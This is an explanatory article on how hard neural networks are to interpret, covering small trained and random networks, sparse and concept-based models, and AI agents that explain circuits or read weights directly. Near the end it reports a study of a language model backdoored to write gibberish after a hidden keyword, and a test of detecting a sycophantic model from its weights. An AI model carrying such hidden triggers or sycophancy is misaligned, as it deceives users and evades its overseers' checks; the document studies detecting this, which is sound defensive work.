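ARC published the collection in January 2026. Others have since described more of the 432-parameter network, but nobody seems to have published a full solution, even though language models can now read and edit other networks' weights directly (*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). In May, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still called this kind of estimation challenging "even for tiny models" once trained.

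### Larger networks with simpler methods

A network with 19 times as many parameters was much easier to explain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has 8,320 parameters, one attention head and no MLP, so its neuron count is zero. The researchers trained 151 versions, which were right 99.92% of the time on average.

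The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the inputs are 10, 20, 30 and 33, then 33 gets about 40 times as much attention as 30 and nearly 98% of the total. The researchers found this with standard methods, and it held for all 151 versions.

Networks can also learn a compact method for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda studied how a network does this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he discussed on AXRP (2023). *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) notes that networks can learn to do such arithmetic "in Fourier space". They represent numbers with waves, or equivalently as positions on circles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles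 add up to 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

A network that places numbers on a circle could use it to add them in more than one way. It could add the two angles. It could also average the two points, because the average of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420, the same as adding their angles. But averaging fails for 3 and 9, because they are on opposite sides of the clock and their average is at the centre, which has no direction. Someone who found the circle but assumed the wrong calculation would therefore mispredict the network's mistakes. ARC counts work on modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks.

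Anthropic researchers found that a small change in design can matter more than size in how hard a network is to understand. In the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, they describe trying to explain networks that recognize handwritten digits. A network that goes straight from 784 pixels to ten scores has 7,850 parameters and is relatively easy to analyze, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. Adding one hidden layer produced neurons that seemed inscrutable. The team found the problem harder than expected and eventually moved on to language models.

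Some small networks may not have a simple method. Stephen Casper trained two networks on secret labelling rules and challenged other researchers to work out the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reports that they didn't find a short program for the second rule but made a strong case that finding one would not be tractable.

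### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues also measured how well they understood the network by using their explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, and it would be infeasible for a larger network.

Shorter proofs use knowledge of the network to skip most of that work. Where the researchers don't know how something behaves, they have to assume the worst. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. They measured missing understanding by counting "unexplained dimensions", the values that somebody would still have to look up to describe the network fully if the proof's assumptions were right. These are four of their 102 proof strategies:

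| Proof strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention rises with size | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify attention to its main direction | 2^22 | 2^12 | 67.5% |

Separating attention from copying made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by 25 points. Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained, though the last two rows show that the relationship isn't exact.

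Most of the lost accuracy comes from the worst-case assumptions. The attention pattern is a product of several matrices, and each matrix can be simplified with only a small error. But assuming that these errors combine in the worst possible way overestimates the total error by orders of magnitude, which makes the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

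For this reason, ARC considers proofs too strict for large networks. It prefers to assume there is no pattern until somebody points one out, as people do when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. ARC wrote such an explanation for the same transformer, roughly following the 2^25-operation proof but estimating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates come much closer to the true accuracy.

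Proof length is a better measure of understanding than a list of labelled parts, because a proof based on a mistaken explanation gives a weak guarantee. But researchers can calculate it only after they have an explanation, and it doesn't include the time they spent looking for one.

### Random weights

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 327,680 randomly chosen weights. They estimated each network's average output over random inputs from its weights, without running it. This suggests that difficulty does not depend mainly on parameter count, because if it did, a network this large should be far too hard to analyze.

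The calculation is easy for a neuron in the first layer. The neuron multiplies 256 random inputs by its weights and adds the results, so the sums follow a bell curve centred on zero. The spread of the curve is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The neuron's average activation is the average of max(0, ·) over this curve, which is about 0.4 times the spread. If the squared weights add up to 2, the spread is 1.41 and the average activation is 0.56.

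In later layers, the inputs are no longer independent or exactly normally distributed, so the method tracks each neuron's average and how pairs of neurons vary together. For more accuracy, it adds corrections that involve three or four neurons at once. With more of these corrections, the error shrinks faster as the network gets wider, so a wide random network can be easier to estimate accurately than a narrow one.

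In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, they could also estimate the probabilities of events that occur around once in 570,000 samples, with a typical error under 30%. Sampling with that much computation would almost certainly have missed such events.

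Nobody selected these weights for what the network does, so under surprise accounting there is no selection to explain. Estimates that assume the weights have no pattern are good because the assumption is true. Training puts patterns into the weights, and the assumption then fails in ways that researchers have to discover. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

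In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC's Jacob Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the network, which he expects to be much harder. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it and use it to improve the estimates. If this works, the work needed to explain a network would depend mainly on how much structure it had learned, and a record of its training might make much of the search for that structure unnecessary.

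The comparison with AlgZoo is not entirely fair. An average output is one narrow fact about a network, and random networks don't do anything useful that needs explaining. The AlgZoo estimates also concern an average, but of a trained network's success at a task.

Depth is a problem even when the weights are random. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of Wu and colleagues' method did worse than sampling. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a contest, with $100,000 in prizes, to find better methods. It began with eight hidden layers, and *predicting a network without running* (jamesrahenry) describes a harder version with 32 layers, or about 2.1 million weights. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a July entry that had 2.7 times less squared error than the sampling baseline. But the entry ran every network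 on the same carefully spaced inputs, so it was closer to clever sampling than to an analysis of the weights.

ARC had also hoped that structural estimates could always beat sampling by at least a small, slowly growing factor. In December, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported that this is possible for several kinds of problem but not all. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which does not affect the original conjecture that structural estimates can at least match sampling.

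### A network built by hand

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network that engineers designed from start to finish. All its weights are whole numbers, and it outputs 0 for almost every input. The puzzle was to find out what the network does.

A student called Alex started with the last two layers and quickly saw that they compare a 16-byte number with a fixed one. He tried to trace the rest by hand but made no progress. He then simplified the network by merging neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated another neuron, which reduced it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. After more simplification, an automatic solver got stuck with 20,000 variables left.

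Alex solved the puzzle by reasoning that its designer wanted a network that was solvable but hard to reverse. That suggested a hash function, a standard calculation that scrambles data irreversibly. The layer widths repeated 32 times, so he compared the network's values with those of common hash functions and found that MD5 matched. He could then map the network's neurons to the variables in MD5.

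Alex recognized MD5 because people had already described and named it, which may not be true of the methods that networks learn in training. The explanation "it computes MD5" is also false for inputs longer than 32 characters, where the network gives the wrong hash because of a bug that its designers didn't know about. Alex spent two days tracing that bug.

### Comparing the cases

| Network | Parameters | Neurons | Known features | Known circuits | Outcome |
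|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgZoo, two inputs | 10 | 2 | Not counted | Not counted | Fully explained |
| AlgZoo, three inputs | 32 | 4 | Not counted | Not counted | More or less fully explained |
| AlgZoo, ten inputs | 432 | 16 | 5; total unknown | 1, with five neurons; total unknown | Partly explained |
| Digit classifier with no hidden layer | 7,850 | 0 | Not counted | Not counted | Fairly easy to analyze |
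| Largest-of-four transformer | 8,320 | 0 | 1 main direction in attention | 2 (attention and copying) | Main method explained |
| Random network, four hidden layers | 327,680 | 1,024 | None learned | None learned | Average output estimated |
| Jane Street's puzzle | Unknown | About 2 million nodes | Unknown | 32 repeated blocks | Identified as MD5 with a bug |

Modular addition isn't in the table because it is a task that researchers have studied in several networks, rather than a single case.

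Parameter count and neuron count both rank the three AlgZoo networks correctly by difficulty. Across the whole table, parameter count does badly, because the 432-parameter network has been harder to explain than networks many times its size. Neuron count correctly predicts that the digit classifier and the transformer are easy to explain, but for the transformer this is partly luck, since the count ignores attention. Neuron count also fails for the random network, which has 64 times as many neurons as the 432-parameter network.

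The transformer has few features and circuits, which fits its simple explanation. But researchers know those counts because they found the explanation, and they don't have them for the 432-parameter network. Effective dimensionality also looks promising for the transformer, where the strongest component of the attention pattern is about 620 times as large as the next. However, a random network's average output is easy to estimate even though its weights have no dominant directions.

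The amount of selection, which isn't one of the five candidates, fits the cases better. It is zero for the random network and perhaps 40 bits for the smallest AlgZoo network. For the 432-parameter network, the only available figure is an upper limit of 13,824 bits, the size of its weights at four bytes each. That limit is the parameter count multiplied by 32, so it can't predict any better than the parameter count does.

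These cases are too few to prove much. The three AlgZoo networks can be ranked in six orders, so a meaningless quantity has a one-in-six chance of ranking them correctly. With five unrelated, meaningless quantities, the chance that at least one would do so is about 60%. Researchers also judged the outcomes by different standards and published little about how many hours the work took. The full AlgZoo collection could support a better comparison because it contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of tasks. Several researchers could try to explain the same dozen networks to a fixed standard and record how long each one took.

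## Networks of the same size that differ in difficulty

A forecast based on size gives two networks of equal size the same difficulty. If their difficulty differs by a factor of ten, the forecast can be wrong by about that much, even if somebody has measured exactly how effort grows with size. Nobody seems to have timed researchers as they explain pairs of equal-sized networks, but several studies have compared how well people can interpret the parts of different networks, or how many parts a behaviour involves.

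### People rating vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel paid people online to judge units from nine image models for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). A unit is a neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then predicted which of two new images would activate it more, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

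The nine models ranged from 6.8 million parameters, in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1, where Cammarata's team found the curve detectors), to 89 million. Participants scored about 80% on all of them. Training on 400 million images instead of one million made little difference, and participants scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet.

These scores suggest that unit count predicts labelling costs better than parameter count does. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that rating all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 each.

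However, the test was easy, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When the researchers repeated it with slightly less extreme images on two models, scores fell sharply. Models that score similarly on the easy test might differ on a harder one. Units in the same model also differed considerably, which an average does not show.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. The first model had beaten the second by 83% to 80% in the original study, but the second was ahead by 27 points to 23 when scores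 were measured from these baselines.

Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers, showed people what activates a latent, and asked them to click on the part of a new image where it would activate. This meant people couldn't find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Five of the models had the same basic design and size but different training, and their scores ranged from 71 to 86. The sixth was smaller and scored 80.3, higher than four of the five larger models.

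The highest-scoring model learned from labelled images, and the lowest-scoring model, DINOv2, learned from unlabelled ones. Participants who described DINOv2's latents in words were more confident than those who described any other model's, but their descriptions were among the least accurate. Researchers' confidence that they understand a model may therefore be a poor measure of progress.

Colin and colleagues found that models whose latents fired in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret (rank correlation 0.91). They found no significant link between interpretability and performance on tasks such as classifying images, but with only six models, they could easily have missed one. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier looked for a similar effect of concentrated activity in single units and found nothing reliable.

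Automated ratings show larger differences between models than the 2023 study found. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that interpretability differs strongly between common vision models, and that penalizing activity during training improves it.

### One attention head or fifty

Differences between language models can look much larger. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families by ablating attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, until a model lost 80% of its performance on a task. These are the numbers of ablations for the two models with about 1.5 billion parameters:

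| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 50 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 |
| Choosing the right name | 2 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the gap to the design of the attention layers. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head brings over. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which heads have separate queries but share keys and values in groups. This saves memory when the model runs. With h heads and n sets of keys and values in a layer, the number of heads that share each set is

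r = h / n

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and 2 sets per layer, so six heads share each set. Disabling one set disrupts all six.

Some of the gap may therefore come from how ablations are counted. If each ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B disabled a whole group, the single ablation for facts affected six heads, compared with 50 in Pythia-1.4B. For repeated sequences, six ablations could have affected up to 36 heads, more than Pythia's 22.

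Venkatesh also tested the two models on different facts, using 84 that all the Pythia models could recall and 230 that all the Qwen2.5 models could recall, and phrased the prompts differently for each family. The choice of facts can greatly change the number of ablations needed. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 on the 84 shared facts but only 4 on the larger set of facts that it could recall itself.

As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in training data, training methods and tokenization. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

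Even a fair comparison would measure how easily a behaviour breaks, not how easily somebody can explain it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important head for both facts and names was in the first layer, so it may supply something that nearly every later calculation needs. Finding such a head is quick, but explaining how the model gets from "France" to "Paris" could still take months.

### The same model with fewer connections

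A better-controlled comparison starts with one model and changes its attention. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this with GPT-2 small and with OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. They added a gate to each connection through which an attention head can move information between two positions. The probability that a gate opens depends on how well the query and key match. They then trained each model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction error close to a chosen target.

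In GPT-2 small, only 0.22% of the connections stayed open, and the loss rose by about 0.02, equivalent to lowering the probability of each correct token by 2%. In OLMo-7B, only 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose by about 0.04, equivalent to lowering that probability by 4%.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuits that preserved 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on several tasks. The original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the altered ones, and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections. GPT-2 small needed 61 heads to copy the next letter in a repeated sequence, but only 9 after the change. Calculating which heads carried information between features took minutes instead of hours.

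This is the strongest evidence here that networks of equal size can differ in difficulty, because the parameter count stayed almost the same and performance hardly changed. The size of the difference depends on what someone has to explain. If most of the work is finding out what each head does, a reduction of 1.4 to 4.5 times is useful but modest. If most of it is tracing connections, the difference could be much larger. The method leaves the MLPs, which contain nearly half of GPT-2 small's parameters, as densely connected as before.

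### Forcing most weights to zero

OpenAI researchers went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by restricting the weights throughout a model. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two nonzero weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. They began training without a limit, then gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

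These models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. A search then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error, though not necessarily the same size.

One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

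Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and the full model made that mistake when they tested it. Correctly predicting a new error is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit alone.

The researchers examined three circuits by hand, which took roughly one working day each. This is a rare record of human effort, but each day's work explained only one use of a circuit's components. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and components left out of the simplified explanation have another 1,217. The researchers thought the bracket circuit would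 be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

Parameter count can also predict the wrong change in difficulty for these models. When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its predictions improved and its circuits became smaller. Counting only nonzero weights would predict no change, while the length of the model's description would predict slightly more work, because the nonzero weights have more possible positions.

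At a given model size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense matrices. The researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

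Some of the circuits may also be misleading. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated the main results but found that the search could produce a circuit that performed well on a nonsense task. The full model presumably has no mechanism for such a task, so the search must have assembled one from parts that normally do other things. In other cases, parts played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. A 16-fold reduction in circuit size may therefore overstate how much easier the model is to explain correctly.

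### Models trained around 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops language models designed to be interpretable, reports that its models become easier to interpret as they grow. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text using a library of about 33,000 concepts. They inserted a concept module just before the model's output step. It splits the final activation, h, into three parts:

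h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the labelled concepts, u is the contribution of about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The output step is linear, so the score for each possible next token is the sum of the three contributions. If they are 5, 3 and 2, the two sets of concepts together account for 80% of the score.

The team trained models of different sizes and used the trends to forecast four measures for Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters:

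| Measure | Better when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of output scores due to concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their labels, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with training compute in the smaller models. Compute combines the number of parameters, P, with the number of training tokens, D, so the team also fitted a formula that separates the two:

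measure = e ± (A × P^−α + B × D^−β)

The constants differ for each measure, and e is the value the measure approaches as models and datasets grow. The formula fitted the smaller models better. Detection and overlap improved mostly with more parameters, while the match with human labels improved mostly with more data. So two models of the same size can differ because one has trained for longer.

But the better fit did not always give a better forecast. The formula predicted an overlap of 0.62 for Steerling-8B, but the actual overlap was 1.55. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) says the overlap was better than predicted, but that is true only of the forecast from compute alone. Overlap also rose sharply in the last third of the model's main training run, so training the same model for longer doesn't always reduce it.

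The company has a commercial interest in showing that its approach works at scale, and it chose both the measures and the models. The comparison may also make the larger models look better because the concept library stayed the same size throughout. The concept module took up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models had little capacity left for anything else.

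A more basic limit, which Guide Labs acknowledges, is that the measures test an interface the company built into the model. The measures can show that a concept contributed to the next word, but not how the layers before the interface, which contain most of the parameters, computed that the concept was relevant. The 87.6% share also includes the unlabelled concepts, which somebody would still have to interpret.

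A labelled concept also does not always give control over the model. When Madsen and colleagues tried to strengthen individual concepts in a late version of Steerling-8B, roughly a third never became active at any setting. They link this problem to the less common concepts. Describing the concept in the prompt gave better results overall. The team planned further training partly to fix this.

### What has to stay fixed

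Changes in training can affect circuit size as much as a very large change in parameter count. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b, parameters grew twentyfold but circuits grew only about sixfold. At that rate, a model would need about 100 times as many parameters for its circuits to be 16 times larger, the difference OpenAI's researchers found between sparse and ordinary models. The studies define connections differently, so the comparison is rough.

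A team that wants to forecast effort from size should therefore compare models with the same architecture (including attention design), the same training method, and the same penalties or limits, if any, on weights and activations. The amount of training data should either stay proportional to size or be a separate term in the forecast, as in Guide Labs' second formula.

The task, the unit and the standard of explanation must also stay the same. Otherwise, the team may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model, as with the 4 and 93 ablations for Pythia-6.9B.

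Under these conditions, researchers could record their hours on several small models and extrapolate to a larger one. Guide Labs has tried this with its four measures, but nobody has done it with hours of human work. If the larger model used a new attention design or a different training method, the researchers would need to study at least one small model with the same change before relying on the rate from their earlier models.

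## AI systems as the workforce

AI agents now do much of the work that researchers used to measure in human hours. An agent is a language model that can run experiments, look at the results and decide what to do next. Its effect on the budget depends on two things:

cost = number of units × (price of explaining one + price of checking one)

The units may be neurons, latents, circuit components or pairs of these. Cheaper labour lowers the price of explaining each unit but doesn't change how the number of units grows with the network. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, for example, a hundredfold fall in price lets a team explain a hundred times as many neurons for the same money. If the team has to examine every pair of neurons, the same fall in price lets it cover only ten times as many neurons.

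Checking also limits how much time agents can save. Suppose one person takes ten minutes to explain a component and another takes five to check the explanation. An agent that explains components in almost no time cuts the total by about two-thirds, but the total can't fall much further until checking gets faster too.

### Agents that explain circuits

Language models describe neurons and latents for a few cents each or less, mostly by reading examples, but explaining a circuit component usually takes experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent that explains the components of circuits somebody has already located. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by changing the component's output. If the proposal fails, it proposes another role, up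 to three in total.

They tried HyVE on 84 circuits with 163 components, in small transformers trained to follow known programs. The programs supplied the right answers.

| Model running the agent | Right type of component | Description quality (0 to 1) | Right overall task | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | $0.92 |
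| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | $0.40 |

These costs range from 21 to 91 cents per component. The agents' first guesses almost always followed from their observations, and most problems arose when they tried to test those guesses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

Khan and colleagues then tested HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. With Claude, HyVE described eight of the ten components correctly. With Gemini, which had written the best descriptions in the first experiment, HyVE described one correctly and seven incorrectly, often because it mistook a signal that accompanies the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are a small sample, but the reversal suggests that accuracy on artificial circuits poorly predicts accuracy on natural ones.

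One attention head in that circuit carries the third number only when two other heads fail. The agent ablated this head alone and saw no effect, so it rejected its first hypothesis. It then proposed that the head was a backup and confirmed this by ablating all three heads together. Backup components therefore require extra rounds of experiments, whether an agent or a person is doing the work.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on six circuits that people had already explained. The agent used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but so did those of a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

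Agreement with published work was weak evidence, partly because the model behind the agent could list the heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit and their roles from memory. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 passages.

### Finding a shorter explanation

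An AI system can reduce the number of units by finding a shorter explanation than the one people planned to write. The best examples come from weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads, edits or writes a network's weights directly instead of training it.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT introduced the idea in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game it had been trained to play. Astra also wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that Astra couldn't tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but could when allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

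Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra write new Breakout networks, then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn one of the networks back into ordinary code. Both models could analyze the weights but not run the network. Astra took about four minutes and Claude about six. At the token prices listed by the software developer Simon Willison, the output cost 45 cents for Astra and 74 cents for Claude. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

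The explanation fits in a few sentences. Two units record the ball's direction, four compute where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network does not use information about the bricks. Someone who planned to study all 32 units in the first layer would have found that the other 26 do nothing.

This network has a short explanation because Astra designed a strategy first and then translated it into weights. Trained networks gave much poorer results. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play Whac-A-Mole, and Astra named the game and located all nine holes. But it inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when this requires a separate action. A person can see the holes in a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights, but not the rule about whacking.

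For some tasks, a comparably short program may not exist. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. A trained network of the same design reached 96.7%.

### Size or learned structure

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani) tested these abilities much more widely. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks in 56 families. The tasks include repairing damaged networks, merging two networks into one and finding the largest output a network can produce. Astra could write and run programs that analyze the weights, but it couldn't train or fit anything and could run each network at most 50 times. The researchers checked that each problem had a valid answer, that the files didn't reveal it and that a set of simple methods failed to find it.

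They kept the networks small so that nobody could blame failures on size. The trained networks had at most about 400,000 parameters. A program constructed the weights of the others, the largest of which had about 2.4 million parameters.

Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, including all 448 in which the weights alone settle the answer. The failures were concentrated in one group:

| Kind of problem | Passed | Failure rate |
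|---|---|---|
| Constructed weights | 478 of 478 | 0% |
| Learned weights, no unseen data needed | 226 of 241 | 6% |
| Answer depends on real data that Astra can't see | 514 of 742 | 31% |

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data. The other two came from a task in which Astra had to write a classifier using only the names of its classes.

On this evidence, learned structure matters more than size, at least among small networks. The largest constructed network had six times as many parameters as the largest trained one, yet no constructed network caused a failure. One recurrent network contained six counters, and Astra had to find how many steps its outputs took to repeat, which could be more than 10^13. Astra solved all 20 instances without running the network, by reading each counter's period from the weights and combining the periods arithmetically. For example, counters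 that repeat every 4 and 6 steps repeat together every 12.

But learned weights alone caused few failures. Most failures occurred when Astra also needed to know how the network behaved on photographs or other real data. In one task, it had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It averaged the two breeds' weights, exactly or approximately, and failed all ten instances.

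For example, suppose breed A has weights (4, 0), breed B has weights (0, 4), and a photograph of breed A produces the features (1, 0). Breed A's weights give a score of 4, but averaging the two breeds' weights gives (2, 2) and a score of only 2, so an unrelated breed with a score of 3 would rank higher. Taking the larger of each pair of weights gives (4, 4) and restores the score of 4. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra that the features are never negative, it found this rule and passed eight of the ten.

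The missing knowledge was a single fact about the network. In several other families with many failures, programs of 2 to about 40 lines solved many of the instances. The hard part was finding the short solution, and a count of parameters or neurons doesn't measure that difficulty.

The benchmark can't fully separate the two causes, because every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used learned weights. The researchers also made tasks harder until Astra began to fail, so the pass rates don't describe networks in general. Difficulty also depends on which model does the work. Astra passed 13 of 30 instances from tasks that were especially hard for it, while a later version, Astra 6.2, passed 29. Some of that gain probably arose because the instances were chosen from those on which the first model had done worst.

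In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks of different sizes on simulated patient records, hid an unusual relationship in most of the datasets, and asked Astra to find it from the weights. Without tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. With a tool for calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and the typical attempt took 13 minutes. Larger networks had been harder mainly because they required more arithmetic than Astra could do unaided.

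Astra did equally well when the tool hid the network's weights and gave it only the predictions. The experiment therefore measured how well Astra could find out what a network does, which is easier than finding out how the network does it. Astra would have given the same explanation for two networks that made the same predictions through different mechanisms.

### Catching a plausible mistake

Agents can produce explanations faster than people can read them, and the wrong ones often look convincing. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the one that best matched a concept. In a typical search, an agent wrote 33 to 115 test passages and compared 14 to 80 latents.

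Claude Opus 5 found a latent that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which also activated the latent, and concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat". In another search, the same model designed a good test but ignored the result, choosing a latent for Portuguese even though it had responded more strongly to an English sentence than to the Portuguese original.

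The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing latents that separate text relevant to a concept from other text, close to the 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. In a stricter test, which exposed more mistakes, the researchers strengthened each latent to see whether the model wrote more about the concept. The best agent scored 31.5 on this test and the experts 57.8. Somebody who ran only the first test would have accepted many latents that have little influence on what the model writes.

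The number of inputs needed to catch a mistake in an explanation depends on whether the checker can choose inputs likely to expose it. One well-chosen phrase was enough to expose the mistake about the cat latent. If the inputs are random and the explanation fails on a fraction f of them, the checker needs about 3/f inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. That is about 300 inputs for a failure rate of one in 100, and 30,000 for one in 10,000.

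Hidden behaviour is the worst case. Goworek and colleagues trained a language model to write gibberish after a particular keyword. Astra compared the model's weights with those of a clean model and identified the altered one in all ten attempts, but it mistook some rarely used tokens for the trigger and never found the real keyword. Tests on ordinary text would almost never reveal this error, because the keyword would rarely appear.

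Agents can do some of the checking themselves. In WEBench problems that depended on unseen data, Astra passed 45% of the time when it made no check, 66% when it checked by calculation and 80% when it ran the network. The problems differed, so this doesn't prove that checking caused the higher pass rates. Some checks were useless. When Astra merged two classifiers, it tested the result on the same artificial images it had used to design the merger, which didn't reveal the errors.

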